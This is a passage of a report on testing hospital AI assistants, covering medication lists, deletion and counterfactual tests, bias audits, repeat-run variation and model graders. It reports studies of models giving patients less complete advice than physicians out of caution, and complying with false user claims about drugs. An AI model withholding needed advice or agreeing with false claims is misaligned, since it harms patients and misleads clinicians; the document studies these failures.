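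Llama 3.1 8B gave correct answers to 58.0% of the questions and complete answers to 34.6%. Extra training on dated examples raised these figures to 64.7% and 46.3%. The model was small even in 2025, so its errors are more useful than its scores. A hospital can write questions of all three kinds from its own records, such as "Has this patient's creatinine risen since March?"

Jiang and colleagues point out that TIMER-Eval doesn't test whether a model recognises that a later entry replaces an earlier one. Every ward has this problem. Suppose last year's discharge letter lists a blood-pressure drug, and a clinic letter from this spring stops it because of the patient's kidneys. A model that combines every entry will still include the drug. A model that relies on the newest document can also be wrong, because doctors often copy old text into new notes, and this morning's note may contain last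 year's drug list. The assistant has to work out when each fact was true, which may differ from the date on the document.

The closest thing to a test is in Vera Zúñiga's synthetic notes, which included values from earlier visits and readings that had since been replaced. Models extracted the right values from these notes with very high overall accuracy. But the notes were short, and an overall figure doesn't show how the models handled the replaced readings. Nobody seems to have measured this properly on long, real records.

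### Long drug lists and heavy workloads

Replaced entries do most harm in medication reconciliation, in which a clinician compares all the sources to establish what a patient is taking. *Serialisation Strategy Matters* (Pator, 2026) tested a simplified version with 200 synthetic patients and five models that a hospital could run itself. The models received the patient's prescriptions in one of four formats and had to list the active drugs. One model produced almost no usable output. The other four left out active drugs more often than they listed wrong ones, with precision higher than recall in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and format and equal to it in the last.

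Smaller models reached their limit at about seven to ten active drugs. The woman takes ten, so she is the kind of patient they fail on. The largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged an F1 of 99.6% on the raw data. When it read the same prescriptions as a timeline, its F1 fell to 87.4%, and it got nothing right for 25 of the 200 patients. The way a vendor's software arranges the record can therefore matter as much as the model, so the system needs retesting when the format changes.

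Even the 99.6% score comes from an easier task than the ward's, where some drugs, such as the warfarin in the family doctor's letter, aren't labelled "active" or "stopped". Every prescription in Pator's data had a label of this kind, so the models only had to select the right labels.

Workload is another source of error. The ward assistant may draft plans for 20 patients before the morning round, and a vendor could save money by putting several patients or tasks into one request. In 2024, *Study Identifies Strategy for AI Cost-Efficiency in Health Care Settings*, from Mount Sinai in New York, described tests of this approach that combined several notes and questions.

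*Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads* (Klang, Omar and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on batches of 5 to 80 tasks. The tasks were finding research abstracts, extracting facts from discharge notes and calculating doses. Either a single model handled the whole batch, or a controller sent each task to a separate copy of the model and collected the answers.

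| Arrangement | 5 tasks | 80 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One model for the batch, average of four models | 73.1% | 16.6% |
| One copy per task, average of four models | 90.6% | 65.3% |
| One model for the batch, GPT-4.1-mini | 96% | 33.9% |
| One copy per task, GPT-4.1-mini | 96% | 91.4% |

Performance differed between the arrangements once a batch had more than ten tasks. Two of the weaker models often returned no valid answer to a large batch, which a hospital would at least notice. GPT-4.1-mini's results are better evidence that accuracy falls as unrelated material accumulates in one request. All four models are small or old, and none of the tasks required clinical reasoning, so a current product may cope with a larger load. A hospital can test this by running the same record alone and then during the busiest hour of the morning. It should also ask the vendor whether the assistant ever handles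 two patients in one request, because that could mix up their results.

### A deletion test for the ward assistant

A hospital can test tracking and noticing separately by editing its own past records. Suppose it chooses 60 patients with pneumonia and has clinicians list twelve inputs that each antibiotic plan needs. For the woman, these might be:

- her age, sex and weight
- her latest creatinine result
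- the penicillin reaction
- warfarin, her other current drugs and her latest clotting test
- her heart tracing, because levofloxacin can disturb the heart's rhythm
- her chest X-ray, oxygen level and blood culture

The assistant then drafts a plan from three versions of each record.

| Version | Change | What a good draft does |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | None | Uses all twelve inputs and reports nothing missing |
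| Deletion | Remove the creatinine result | Starts treatment, orders the test and leaves the timing of later doses open |
| Outdated list | Add last year's drug list, which has two stopped drugs and no warfarin | Keeps warfarin and leaves out the stopped drugs |

In the deletion version, the assistant should still give advice. The first dose of levofloxacin is 750 mg regardless of her kidney function, which affects only the interval before the next dose. Withholding all treatment until the kidney result came back would delay an urgent antibiotic.

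The deletion has to remove every trace of the creatinine result. Staff may have copied it into the admission note, and laboratories often report a kidney function estimate calculated from it. Fox and colleagues mapped 1,791 facts in clinical notes and found that 32% appeared in more than one place. When they tried to remove a fact completely, 44% of the attempts failed their checks, mostly because a trace of the fact remained or the note no longer read naturally. If the assistant finds a surviving copy, the test would wrongly mark it as having missed the gap. The woman's diagnosis of poor kidney function should stay in the record because it gives the assistant a reason to look for the result.

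Three scores keep the results apart:

correct use = inputs used with the right value, date and status ÷ needed inputs present in the record

flagged absence = drafts that report the missing result and leave later doses open ÷ drafts from records without it

false flags = drafts that report a missing input ÷ drafts from complete records

A single score would hide the most important failure here, which is not noticing that an input is missing. Sixty records in three versions each, with twelve inputs per version, give 2,160 checks, and only 60 of them concern the deleted creatinine. An assistant that used every available input correctly but never noticed the deletion would score 2,100 ÷ 2,160, or 97.2%.

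Flagged absence is also misleading by itself, because an assistant could score 100% by ending every draft with "kidney function may be missing". *Judging Is Not Enumerating* compares how often a reviewer finds a planted error with how often it suggests the same correction to a sound list. By that standard, the reviewers' apparent success at finding missing entries disappeared. For the ward assistant, the committee can subtract false flags about creatinine from flagged absence, which gives an assistant that always adds the warning a score of zero.

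Even a low rate of false flags can outnumber the correct ones. Suppose an assistant flags 90% of missing creatinine results and wrongly reports something missing in 10% of complete records. If 2% of the ward's records lack the result, 1,000 drafts will contain 18 correct flags and 98 false ones. Doctors would soon stop reading the flags. The hospital should therefore test the assistant on many more than 60 complete records, which takes little extra work because nobody has to edit them.

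A fourth version could remove something that can't affect the plan, such as the urea result when the severity score is already 3 without it. An assistant that withholds its recommendation in this version is reacting to any gap instead of judging which gaps matter.

The committee should also report a separate result for the outdated list: the share of drafts that bring back a stopped drug or drop the warfarin. It should accept a draft that points out the conflict between the lists and asks a pharmacist to resolve it, as long as the draft treats warfarin as current in the meantime.

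### Required fields and "not found" entries

A vendor can use markers like those in AbsenceBench by giving the assistant a list of required fields. Before the model writes anything, ordinary software searches the record for each field and inserts the result, such as "creatinine: 1.6, this morning" or "creatinine: not found in the past seven days". The gap then appears as text that the model can use and the doctor can see. The software includes the date because an old result can be as dangerous as a missing one.

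The list works only for gaps that someone foresaw. A list for levofloxacin should include an ECG, while a list for another antibiotic may need the drug's blood level. As Fox and colleagues note, nobody can insert a marker without knowing where the gap is. If no form has a field for a fact, such as a recent trip abroad that would suggest an unusual infection, its absence can go unnoticed.

A "not found" entry can also be wrong. If the software searches only the drug chart, it will report no blood thinner for the woman, because the warfarin is in a letter. The model may then treat the failed search as proof that she takes none, which is worse than having no entry. The entry should state where the software looked, and the assistant should keep "unknown" separate from "absent". Models can still confuse the two. Claude Haiku 4.5, which extracted the facts in Vera Zúñiga's main experiment, marked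 an undocumented item as absent about once in every 45 cases.

A long list of inputs leads to needless questions. When Vera Zúñiga's system asked about every missing input, 48.1% of its questions couldn't have changed the decision. In another version, the model only read the note, while ordinary code calculated the range of possible scores and asked only about items that could change the category. This version reached the same accuracy, 99.4%, with about half as many questions. Without the woman's creatinine, such code couldn't determine the interval between doses, so it would request the test.

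The same study tested a version of the system that treated missing values as normal. It placed 8.5% of patients in too low a risk category, compared with 0.1% for the version that checked the possible range. Its accuracy was 91.2%, which might have seemed acceptable. In a harder test, where the simulated clinician sometimes gave wrong answers or none, the version that assumed normal values was slightly more accurate, at 88.0% against 87.0%. It rarely asked anything, so it rarely had to leave a case undecided, but it still placed 8.4% of patients in too low a category, against 0.3%. A committee that compared only accuracy in this test would choose the version that underestimated risk far more often.

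Opus 5.5's accuracy also fell under those conditions, to 83.5%, and it answered too early in 2.7% of cases. The ward assistant will often have no one to ask, because it prepares its drafts before the doctor arrives. It can then only write the question into the draft and make clear which part of the plan depends on the answer.

Fixed rules of this kind suit doses and scores, whose inputs are known in advance. Real records often lack those inputs. Vera Zúñiga found enough information to determine the risk category or kidney function band in only 52% of 584 published case reports. Case reports are selective, so hospital records will probably contain more. Before choosing a remedy, the hospital can count how often each of the twelve inputs is missing from its own records when the assistant runs. If creatinine is usually missing because the laboratory hasn't finished the morning's tests, running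 the assistant an hour later may prevent more errors than improving the prompt.

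## Does the advice change when it should, and only then?

Changing a creatinine result shows whether the assistant's advice depends on the value, while deleting it shows whether the assistant notices the gap. Reviewers can run two tests, each with its own failure rate, on pairs of records that differ by one edit. In an irrelevant-change test, the edit shouldn't affect the advice. In a decisive-change test, the edit changes the right answer, so the advice should change to match.

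unwarranted changes = pairs in which the advice changed ÷ pairs that differ only in an irrelevant detail

missed changes = pairs with right advice before the edit and wrong advice after it ÷ pairs with right advice before the edit

Suppose an assistant drafts "levofloxacin 750 mg every second day" for every patient with pneumonia. If reviewers edit the woman's record to show no health insurance, the draft stays the same, as it should. If they lower her creatinine from 1.6 to 0.8, she needs a daily dose, but the draft doesn't change. The assistant has 0% unwarranted changes and 100% missed changes on these pairs because it ignores her details.

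Consistency is also a poor sign of quality in real models. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, gave models pain cases that differed only in the patient's race and sex. On six of the cases, the pain ratings from the small model Llama 3.2 3B did not change with the patient's race or sex. On 50 others, it usually chose the higher of two opioid doses, although the expert who wrote the cases had always chosen the lower one.

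Clinicians have to decide for each record which details are irrelevant. With a creatinine of 1.0 mg/dL, the woman's estimated clearance is about 45 mL/min, but it would be about 53 for a man of the same age and weight. The usual levofloxacin dose changes at 50, so changing the sex in this record should change the recommended dose.

### MamaBench and decisive changes

*MamaBench* (Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues, 2026) tested decisive changes using 217 pairs of short maternal and child health cases. A three-member medical team wrote them in the patient's or parent's own words. The second case in each pair alters as few details as possible, such as a symptom, a risk factor or the timing, to change the diagnosis. *MamaReason* (2026) points out that some pairs still differ in several observations.

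The main measure, the Bias Trap Rate, is the share of missed changes. Another measure is how often a model got both cases in a pair right.

| Model | Original case right | Missed changes | Both cases right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 54.8% | 50.4% | 27.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.0% | 40.0% | 45.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.4% | 25.6% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.0% | 25.8% | 60.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the team's retrieval method | 81.6% | 20.3% | 65.0% |

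Adewuyi and colleagues interpret the missed changes as "diagnostic fixation", in which a model keeps the original diagnosis after the facts have changed. The rate can't show this because it counts any wrong answer to the second case. Their counts for GPT-4o with the new retrieval method also give little support for fixation. The model got the second case wrong in 60 of the 167 pairs whose first case it got right (36%), and in 18 of the other 50 (also 36%). The second cases may have been harder, since it got 64% of them right, compared with 77% of the first. A hospital that runs such a test should record whether each wrong answer repeated the old advice or gave something new.

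When a tool searches guidelines before it answers, two nearly identical cases tend to bring up the same passages, including some that fit only the original case. The team's method searches separately for details that the first search missed, and adds instructions on how to reason. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, this prevented about ten missed changes in advice, too few to be sure how large the benefit is.

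Jiang and colleagues found no comparable test for long records, where the right advice may depend on a changed result several documents earlier. A hospital can make its own pairs from past records, but it has to change every copy of the result, as in the deletion test.

### IatroBench and the person asking

A model's answer can also depend on who seems to be asking. Gringras (2026) tested this in *IatroBench* with 60 scenarios, registering the hypotheses and analysis plan before the main data collection. The scenarios cover emergencies, medicines, mental health, harm reduction, end-of-life planning and unequal access to care. In most, someone needs specific advice but can't easily get it through the usual route. Six are controls in which caution is the right response. Six models answered each scenario ten times, for a total of 3,600 responses.

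Forty-four of the scenarios form 22 pairs, each presenting the same clinical problem once as a patient's question and once as a physician's. Graders scored each answer for omission harm, from 0 (the person has a workable way forward) to 4 (the model doesn't engage at all). The gap is the score for the patient's version minus the score for the physician's, so a positive gap means the patient got the less complete answer.

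| Grader | Method | Responses scored | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Checklist of critical actions | 785 | +0.38 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Main rubric | 3,600 | +0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Main rubric | About 360 | +0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Main rubric | About 360 | +0.16 |
| GPT-5.2 | Main rubric | About 360 | +0.07 |

The averages cover five models and exclude GPT-5.2's answers, because it returned no text for 73 of its 220 physician versions, nearly always after reaching its output limit. All the graders found a positive gap, but the last two estimates are compatible with no gap.

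The graders disagreed more about which models were responsible for the gap. When Claude Opus 4.6 graded with the checklist, its own answers had the largest gap, +0.65. When Gemini 3 Flash graded, Opus's gap was only +0.06 and Llama 4's was +0.83. A committee therefore shouldn't use these results to choose between products.

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of an omission. Under the main rubric, an answer that offers at least one workable next step can score no worse than 1, even if it withholds the requested advice and refers the person elsewhere. The checklist counts missing critical actions. Opus found some omission harm in 551 of the responses that both graders scored, and Gemini 3 Flash gave 477 of those a zero. Two physicians who used the main rubric agreed with Gemini 3 Flash about as well as they agreed with each other, so replacing the grader wouldn't resolve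 the disagreement. Only seven responses had both physician and checklist scores, too few to validate the checklist.

The checklist results suggest that caution explains part of the gap. Models covered 68.9% of the actions that safety training might discourage when answering the patient's version and 82.0% when answering the physician's. For other actions, the figures were 71.2% and 72.9%. These results come from only eight pairs and one grader, and the contrast between the two kinds of action was not statistically significant when Gringras treated each pair as one observation (p = 0.07). Gringras also predicted that models with more safety training would have larger gaps, but the results did not support this.

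Gringras notes that the paired versions differed in wording and in at least one clinical detail, so the gap can't be attributed to the asker's identity alone. Gringras also notes that the scenarios were chosen to create tension between caution and helpfulness, and that each had to trigger caution in at least four models in pilot tests, so the results don't estimate how often models withhold advice in ordinary use. Some readers may also think that unsupervised patients should get less detail than physicians.

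The ward assistant writes for doctors, but its built-in instructions may not mention that. To test whether this affects the advice, the hospital can keep the record and request the same and change only the line that identifies the reader as a doctor, as a nurse or not at all. The rest of the wording has to stay fixed because broader requests alone lead to more omissions.

### Agreement with a mistaken user

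Users can also lead an assistant to a wrong answer by stating something false. Gringras cites *When Helpfulness Backfires* (2025), in which models complied with 58% to 100% of requests based on an illogical claim about equivalent drugs. Those models are now old, and such requests are easier to recognise as wrong than most mistakes on a ward. The result is a reason to test a current product, but it doesn't predict that product's failure rate.

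For the woman with pneumonia, reviewers could compare a neutral request with one that adds "she has no drug allergies, so use amoxicillin". The assistant should point out the recorded penicillin reaction and propose a different drug. A second pair should contain a true correction, such as a new allergy test that rules out the penicillin allergy. Without the second pair, an assistant that always trusts the old record over the doctor would get a perfect score.

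The ward assistant drafts its plans before anyone types a request, so most of the mistaken claims it encounters will be in other people's notes, such as the doubtful heart failure diagnosis in one of Ismail and colleagues' scenarios. Reviewers can test how it handles such claims by adding a wrong working diagnosis to the admission note and leaving the results unchanged.

### Variation between repeated runs

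A model can change its advice even when the record has not changed, because it usually chooses its words partly at random. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a model identified as Claude Haiku 4.5 ten times on each of 16 invented cases and compared every pair of runs. Its decisions differed in 8.7% of comparisons. The rate was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for urging caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the model had no criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

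Most decisions were stable. For the first model, 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision came out the same in all ten runs, so the variation was concentrated in a few contested decisions.

Random variation makes it hard to tell whether an irrelevant detail changed a model's answer. Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, added a patient's race and sex to 150 exam questions, and six models changed 20.3% of their answers. Some of those changes might have occurred without the edit. The added sentence could also contradict the question, for example by describing a 45-year-old patient before a case about a newborn.

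Bellibatlu and colleagues show how the two sources of change combine. Say the assistant orders a scan with probability p for one version of a patient and q for the other. The chance that one draft of each version will differ is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (p − q)²

The first term on the right is the average rate at which the assistant gives different answers to the same case, and the second is the square of the real difference between the two patients' rates. If p is 60% and q is 50%, the first term is 49% and the second is 1%. One group would lose a sixth of its scans, but the share of changed pairs would be only one percentage point higher than random variation alone produces.

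Reviewers should therefore count the changes in each direction, as well as the total. If the edit has no systematic effect, the changed pairs should split about evenly between gaining and losing the scan. With 25 changed pairs, a split of 18 to 7 or more uneven would occur by chance only about 4% of the time, while 15 to 10 would be unremarkable. Statisticians call this McNemar's test.

Some vendors can reduce the randomness by setting the model's "temperature" to zero. This removed all variation in three of the four models Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer, but not in one they reached through an outside service. The hospital should test with the settings it will use on the ward, because different settings could produce different advice.

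### Differences by sex, ethnicity, income and language

The largest study of unwarranted differences in advice between patients is Omar and colleagues' 2025 paper in *Nature Medicine*. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), the researchers gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models recommended advanced scans more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further tests for low-income patients. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* adds that the models recommended mental health assessments for some groups of LGBTQIA+ patients about six to seven times as often as for other patients. Differences this consistent are unlikely to be random variation, but newer models may behave differently.

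Young and Matthews ran a more recent test in November 2026, with 17 models in 24 configurations. They stated race and sex in some versions of the cases and implied them through names in others. None of the 1,386 comparisons remained statistically significant after they corrected for the total number of tests. Six differences remained significant when they corrected only for the tests within a single configuration, and all six favoured Black patients. On the 50 cases written by a clinician, the largest difference in pain ratings was 0.17 on a ten-point scale.

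The evidence on opioid decisions is weaker because the study couldn't rule out differences of up to about 16 percentage points in some configurations. The choice of product mattered far more. For the same white male patients, the share of responses recommending the high dose ranged from 6% to 93% across configurations.

Omar and colleagues tested different models on different decisions, so these results don't contradict theirs. Other 2026 audits also suggest that the problem depends on the task and the patient characteristic. Young and Matthews describe one that compared triage decisions with patients' later outcomes. It found harmful changes in priority when records mentioned homelessness, psychiatric history or substance use, but not when they mentioned race, language or insurance. An earlier study of three Chinese models, *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, found that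 one, Qwen, suggested less need for pain medication in women and more transfers for uninsured patients.

Language has had less attention. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) tested it by adding a line saying that the patient needs an interpreter, without changing the clinical facts. On the ward, that line should change one part of the plan by adding an interpreter for the discharge instructions. Reviewers should therefore compare the drugs, doses and tests instead of the whole text.

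The choice of patient names needs similar care. One of the models Young and Matthews tested seemed to give patients from every other group slightly higher pain ratings than white men. Nearly all of the difference came from comparisons with one white male name, Greg Baker, and it almost disappeared in comparisons with the other, Todd Walsh. A reviewer who uses only one name per group could mistake the effect of that particular name for bias.

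Telling the model to consider equity is not a reliable remedy. *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts* (2026) added a one-sentence instruction to do so to questions that gave no demographic details. All 47 models sometimes invented details, such as a race or poor access to care, and occasionally changed their answer as a result.

### What a local review can afford

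Irrelevant-change tests take little of clinicians' time because software can make the edits and compare the drugs, doses and orders, and nobody has to write a model answer. The computing can also be cheap. Young and Matthews paid most of the commercial services they used between $0.07 and $6.81 per set of 3,120 short requests, though a full hospital record will cost more to process than a short case.

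The number of records is the harder limit. Bellibatlu and colleagues suggest aiming for about 25 changed pairs, which requires 289 records if the assistant disagrees with itself 8.7% of the time. The requirement ranges from 140 records for their least stable decision to 1,125 for the most stable. At the 8.7% rate, a hospital with 60 records would expect about five changed pairs. Even if all five went against the same group, the result could be chance (p = 0.06).

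More records are more useful than more repetitions for finding an average difference between groups, because ten runs of one record mostly show how the assistant handles that record. Repetition is worthwhile for decisive changes, where a single failure could cause serious harm. If the assistant misses a change in one run out of five, a single run has a 20% chance of exposing the problem, five runs have a 67% chance, and ten have an 89% chance.

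A medium-sized hospital might therefore plan its tests like this.

| Test | Records | Runs | Drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant changes | 300 | Original twice, each of three edited versions once | 1,500 |
| Decisive changes | 30 | Original and edited versions, five times each | 300 |

Running the original twice shows how often the advice changes when the input is identical. Clinicians write the 30 decisive edits, starting with kidney function, allergies and blood thinners, and read the resulting drafts. They also read a sample of the changed pairs from the first test, because software can mistake different wording for a different plan.

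Three irrelevant edits is a small number to test, but a long list would produce false alarms. With seven patient groups and six decisions, there are 42 comparisons, and about two would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. The committee should choose the edits and the main decision for each before it sees any results. For the ward assistant, it could start with homelessness, a psychiatric history and the need for an interpreter. Evidence of harm is stronger for the first two, and the third has had little testing. A psychiatric history can be clinically relevant, so clinicians should first exclude records where it ought to affect treatment. Sex and ethnicity could come next, or first if the vendor has no results for them.

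The records must also leave room for the advice to change. Nine of the 17 configurations that Young and Matthews ran on the clinician-written cases offered an opioid to the white male patients at least 95% of the time, so those configurations could hardly offer one to another group much more often. For the ward assistant, borderline decisions, such as whether to order a scan or move a patient to closer monitoring, will be more informative than decisions every doctor would agree on.

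A small hospital that can't assemble 300 suitable records could ask the vendor for subgroup results on the current product, or pool its records with other hospitals. It can still run the 30 decisive pairs itself.

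## Can the test cases and the graders be trusted?

A measured failure rate depends on the assistant, the answer key, and who or what marks the drafts. If a model grader overlooks missing clotting tests, an assistant that leaves them out will look safe.

In August 2026, Fox and colleagues released the most detailed test so far of how well model graders find errors in clinical notes. They used notes of simulated consultations because their transcripts show what a complete and accurate note could contain.

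### 500 pairs of notes, each with one known error

For each consultation, a model listed the facts in the transcript, and the team corrected a note until it matched them. The team then made copies of the corrected note, each with a single error. Some copies lacked one fact, such as an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin, and others had something added or altered. The main test used 495 of the resulting 500 pairs of notes, 293 with an omission and 202 with an addition or alteration.

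The team built eight graders by combining three choices, each with two options. Each grader either checked only whether the transcript supported the note, or also checked whether anything important was missing. It either answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10. It marked each note either once, or eight times with the results combined. All eight graders used the same OpenAI model, with its reasoning switched off to match the cost and speed limits of ordinary use.

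The first measure compares the two notes in a pair:

paired discrimination = share of pairs in which the flawed note scores lower + ½ × share of ties

Paired discrimination is 1 for a perfect grader and 0.5 for random guessing. One grader scored the flawed note lower in 27% of the omission pairs and gave equal scores in 63%. Ties count as half, so its paired discrimination was 0.27 + 0.315, or about 0.585.

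The eight graders scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content but 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. The weakest therefore did no better than chance at omissions, even when it had graded a complete version of the same note.

In real use, the grader gets one draft, with no complete version to compare it with, and either flags it or doesn't. It should therefore be judged by its detection rate, which is the share of flawed notes it flags, and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of complete notes it flags. One grader flagged 42.3% of the notes with omissions, but it also flagged 32.1% of the complete ones. None of the eight graders flagged notes with omissions reliably more often than complete notes.

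### Wording, voting and prompt optimisation

Changing the instructions helped a little. A grader that the team already used commercially had a line stating that omissions are not errors. Deleting that line made no useful difference. Adding an explicit instruction to report significant omissions raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6%, but false alarms stayed at 12.1%, above the 10% that the team considered workable.

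Marking each note eight times instead of once raised paired discrimination on omissions by only 0.036 on average. Repeated marking reduces random variation but can't correct a weakness that affects every run.

The team also tried prompt optimisation, in which software repeatedly rewrites a grader's instructions and keeps the versions that score better. One rewritten prompt gained 5.2 points of paired discrimination on the 20 consultations used to select it, but did 2.3 points worse than the original prompt on 47 new consultations. A vendor that tunes a grader on a hospital's test cases should therefore show that the gain holds on cases not used for tuning.

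Some of the weakness came from the model and its settings. Letting one plain grader reason at length raised its paired discrimination on omissions from 0.570 to 0.670. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, given the same plain instructions, detected 19.9% of omissions with 2.1% false alarms, far better than the OpenAI model. It was still much better at finding added or altered content (0.961) than omissions (0.683). The size of the problem varied between models, but both families were worse at finding omissions than added or altered content.

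### Listing the facts, then checking each one

Two methods that start from a list of expected facts did better.

In the fact-by-fact method, a model lists the important facts in the transcript, about 39 per consultation, without seeing the note. Another model removes weak or duplicate entries and grades the rest by severity. A grader then checks whether each fact is in the note, and the system flags the note if any critical fact is missing.

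The one-request method puts similar instructions into a single prompt and lets the model reason. The model scores the note out of 10, and any score below 10 counts as a flag. The team ran the method three times and took the majority result.

| Grader | Paired discrimination, added or altered content | Paired discrimination, omissions | Omissions detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only, yes or no, once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
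| Support and completeness, yes or no, eight times | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness, score, eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Fact-by-fact method | 0.661 | 0.795 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One-request method | 0.978 | 0.670 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The one-request method costs about 5 cents per run. The fact-by-fact method costs about 45 cents per note, but it raises fewer false alarms and names the missing fact, so a doctor can check each flag in seconds.

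Both methods still miss most omissions, which makes assistants' omission rates look closer than they are. Suppose one assistant leaves out something important in 10% of its drafts and another in 20%. At the rates in the table, the one-request method would flag 9.3% of the first assistant's drafts and 12.3% of the second's. A committee that compared only the flags would see a gap of 3 percentage points when the true gap is 10.

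The method for combining the fact-by-fact results into a verdict also matters. When the team averaged the checks into a coverage score, complete notes averaged 95.3% and flawed ones 92.9%. The gap was small because one missing fact hardly changes an average over nearly 40 facts. On a subset of the notes, with false alarms held at 2.1%, the averaged score detected 7.6% of omissions, while the rule about critical facts detected 20.6% from the same checks.

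The fact-by-fact method is weak at catching additions and alterations because an invented drug doesn't remove any fact from the list. A hospital that uses it needs a separate grader for wrong statements. Neither method reliably catches a fact that is missing from its proper place but still appears elsewhere, as when a draft drops warfarin from the drug list and mentions it only in the discussion. Of 57 such notes, the fact-by-fact method flagged none and the one-request method flagged four.

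The rates also changed when the team tried both methods on real output from commercial AI scribes, which turn recorded consultations into clinical notes. On these 261 notes, false alarms rose to 22.4% for the fact-by-fact method and 44.2% for the one-request method. Some of those alarms were probably correct, since the notes counted as sound may have contained unconfirmed errors. After the team reset the one-request method's threshold on these notes, the method detected 32.2% of omissions with 5.2% false alarms. A hospital would have to reset the threshold on its own drafts.

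It would also need a different list, based on what the woman's plan needs, such as the twelve inputs in the deletion test. A ward record contains thousands of facts that a plan can properly leave out, so listing everything in her record would produce many false alarms.

### Commercial interests and contrary results

Fox and colleagues work for Composo, a company that builds evaluation tools, and they designed the fact-by-fact method themselves. The lead author is also the physician who checked many of the results. In ten cases where the method and an ordinary grader disagreed, this physician agreed with the method every time, without knowing which verdict came from which grader. However, the team's own commercial grader did badly on omissions, and the team published its prompts and verdicts for others to check.

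*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a Johns Hopkins University study, independently supports the negative result. It tested three models as graders of answers to patients' medical questions. Their AUC, the probability that a grader ranks a randomly chosen incomplete answer as worse than a complete one, was between 0.49 and 0.66, where 0.5 is random guessing. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers.

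Counting matching verdicts can overstate how well a grader agrees with a clinician, because the two may reach the same verdict for different reasons. When both called an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on the reason only 24.6% of the time. In one case, the clinician's reason was a missing warning about weights that could fall on the patient's abdomen, while the grader's was a missing warning about pre-eclampsia.

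The answer key for one of that study's two sets of answers is less than ideal, because GPT-4.1 produced it by applying the clinicians' criteria. The graders did worse on the other set, which clinicians had judged directly, scoring 0.49 to 0.56.

*LLM Judges Align with Clinicians on Clinical Summaries* reports that Croxford and colleagues (2025) found that model graders agreed with physicians about as closely as physicians agreed with each other. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* describes this kind of test, in which models and experts rate summaries on the same quality scale and researchers measure how closely the ratings match. A grader can do well on this test and still fail to notice that a summary omits an allergy, because one missing fact may barely change the overall quality rating.

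Graders also seem reliable when they check statements that are in the text. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which an AI checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in summaries of hospital stays. A committee can therefore reasonably rely more on a model grader's count of wrong statements than on its count of omissions.

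Human readers can miss errors too. In a study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. They missed omissions about as often as wrong statements.

### Reference notes with errors of their own

A common way to grade a draft note is to compare it with one a clinician wrote. Fox and colleagues considered this for their benchmark and first checked the clinicians' notes against the transcripts. All 98 notes from two public collections had at least one discrepancy that could affect care, with an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Missing facts were the most common problem. Some notes also dropped expressions of doubt, recording "i think you've got a little contusion" as a definite diagnosis.

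The 100% figure needs some caution because a single model did the checking with strict criteria, and the notes in one collection were short summaries by design. But even if half the discrepancies were trivial, these notes would be a poor answer key, because a grader would penalise a draft for including a true fact that the clinician had left out.

The same thing can happen on the ward if the hospital grades the assistant against the plans its doctors signed at the time. Suppose the doctor who treated the woman with pneumonia forgot the clotting tests. An assistant that ordered them would lose a point, and one that also forgot them would gain a point. The signed plans are useful for finding disagreements, but clinicians should decide who was right in each case by reviewing the patient's record.

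### Agreement beyond chance

Vendors often support a grader by reporting how often it agrees with clinicians. When most drafts are sound, that figure can be high for a useless grader. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance.

Suppose a clinician and a grader mark the same 100 drafts. Each fails ten, but they fail only four of the same drafts. They both pass 84, so they agree on 88. By chance they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or 0.33. A grader that passed every draft without reading it would agree with the clinician more often, 90% of the time, but its kappa would be 0.

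The severity ratings in Fox and colleagues' study show the same effect. Two successive versions of one company's model rated 171 details as critical, supporting or peripheral. They gave the same rating to 66% of the details, but about 59% would have matched by chance alone. Kappa was therefore only 0.177, about as low as in the cardiology study by Chen and colleagues.

The team then wrote a rubric with definitions and examples. One criterion is whether the next clinician would plausibly act differently if the error stood. Two models from different companies used the rubric to grade 683 details and reached a kappa of 0.662. The graders and most of the details had also changed, so the rubric may not account for the whole rise in agreement. In a comparison closer to the original, kappa was 0.50 to 0.56. The rubric also raised the share of details that one model called critical from 51% to 64%,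 and closer agreement between graders does not necessarily mean that their grades are more accurate.

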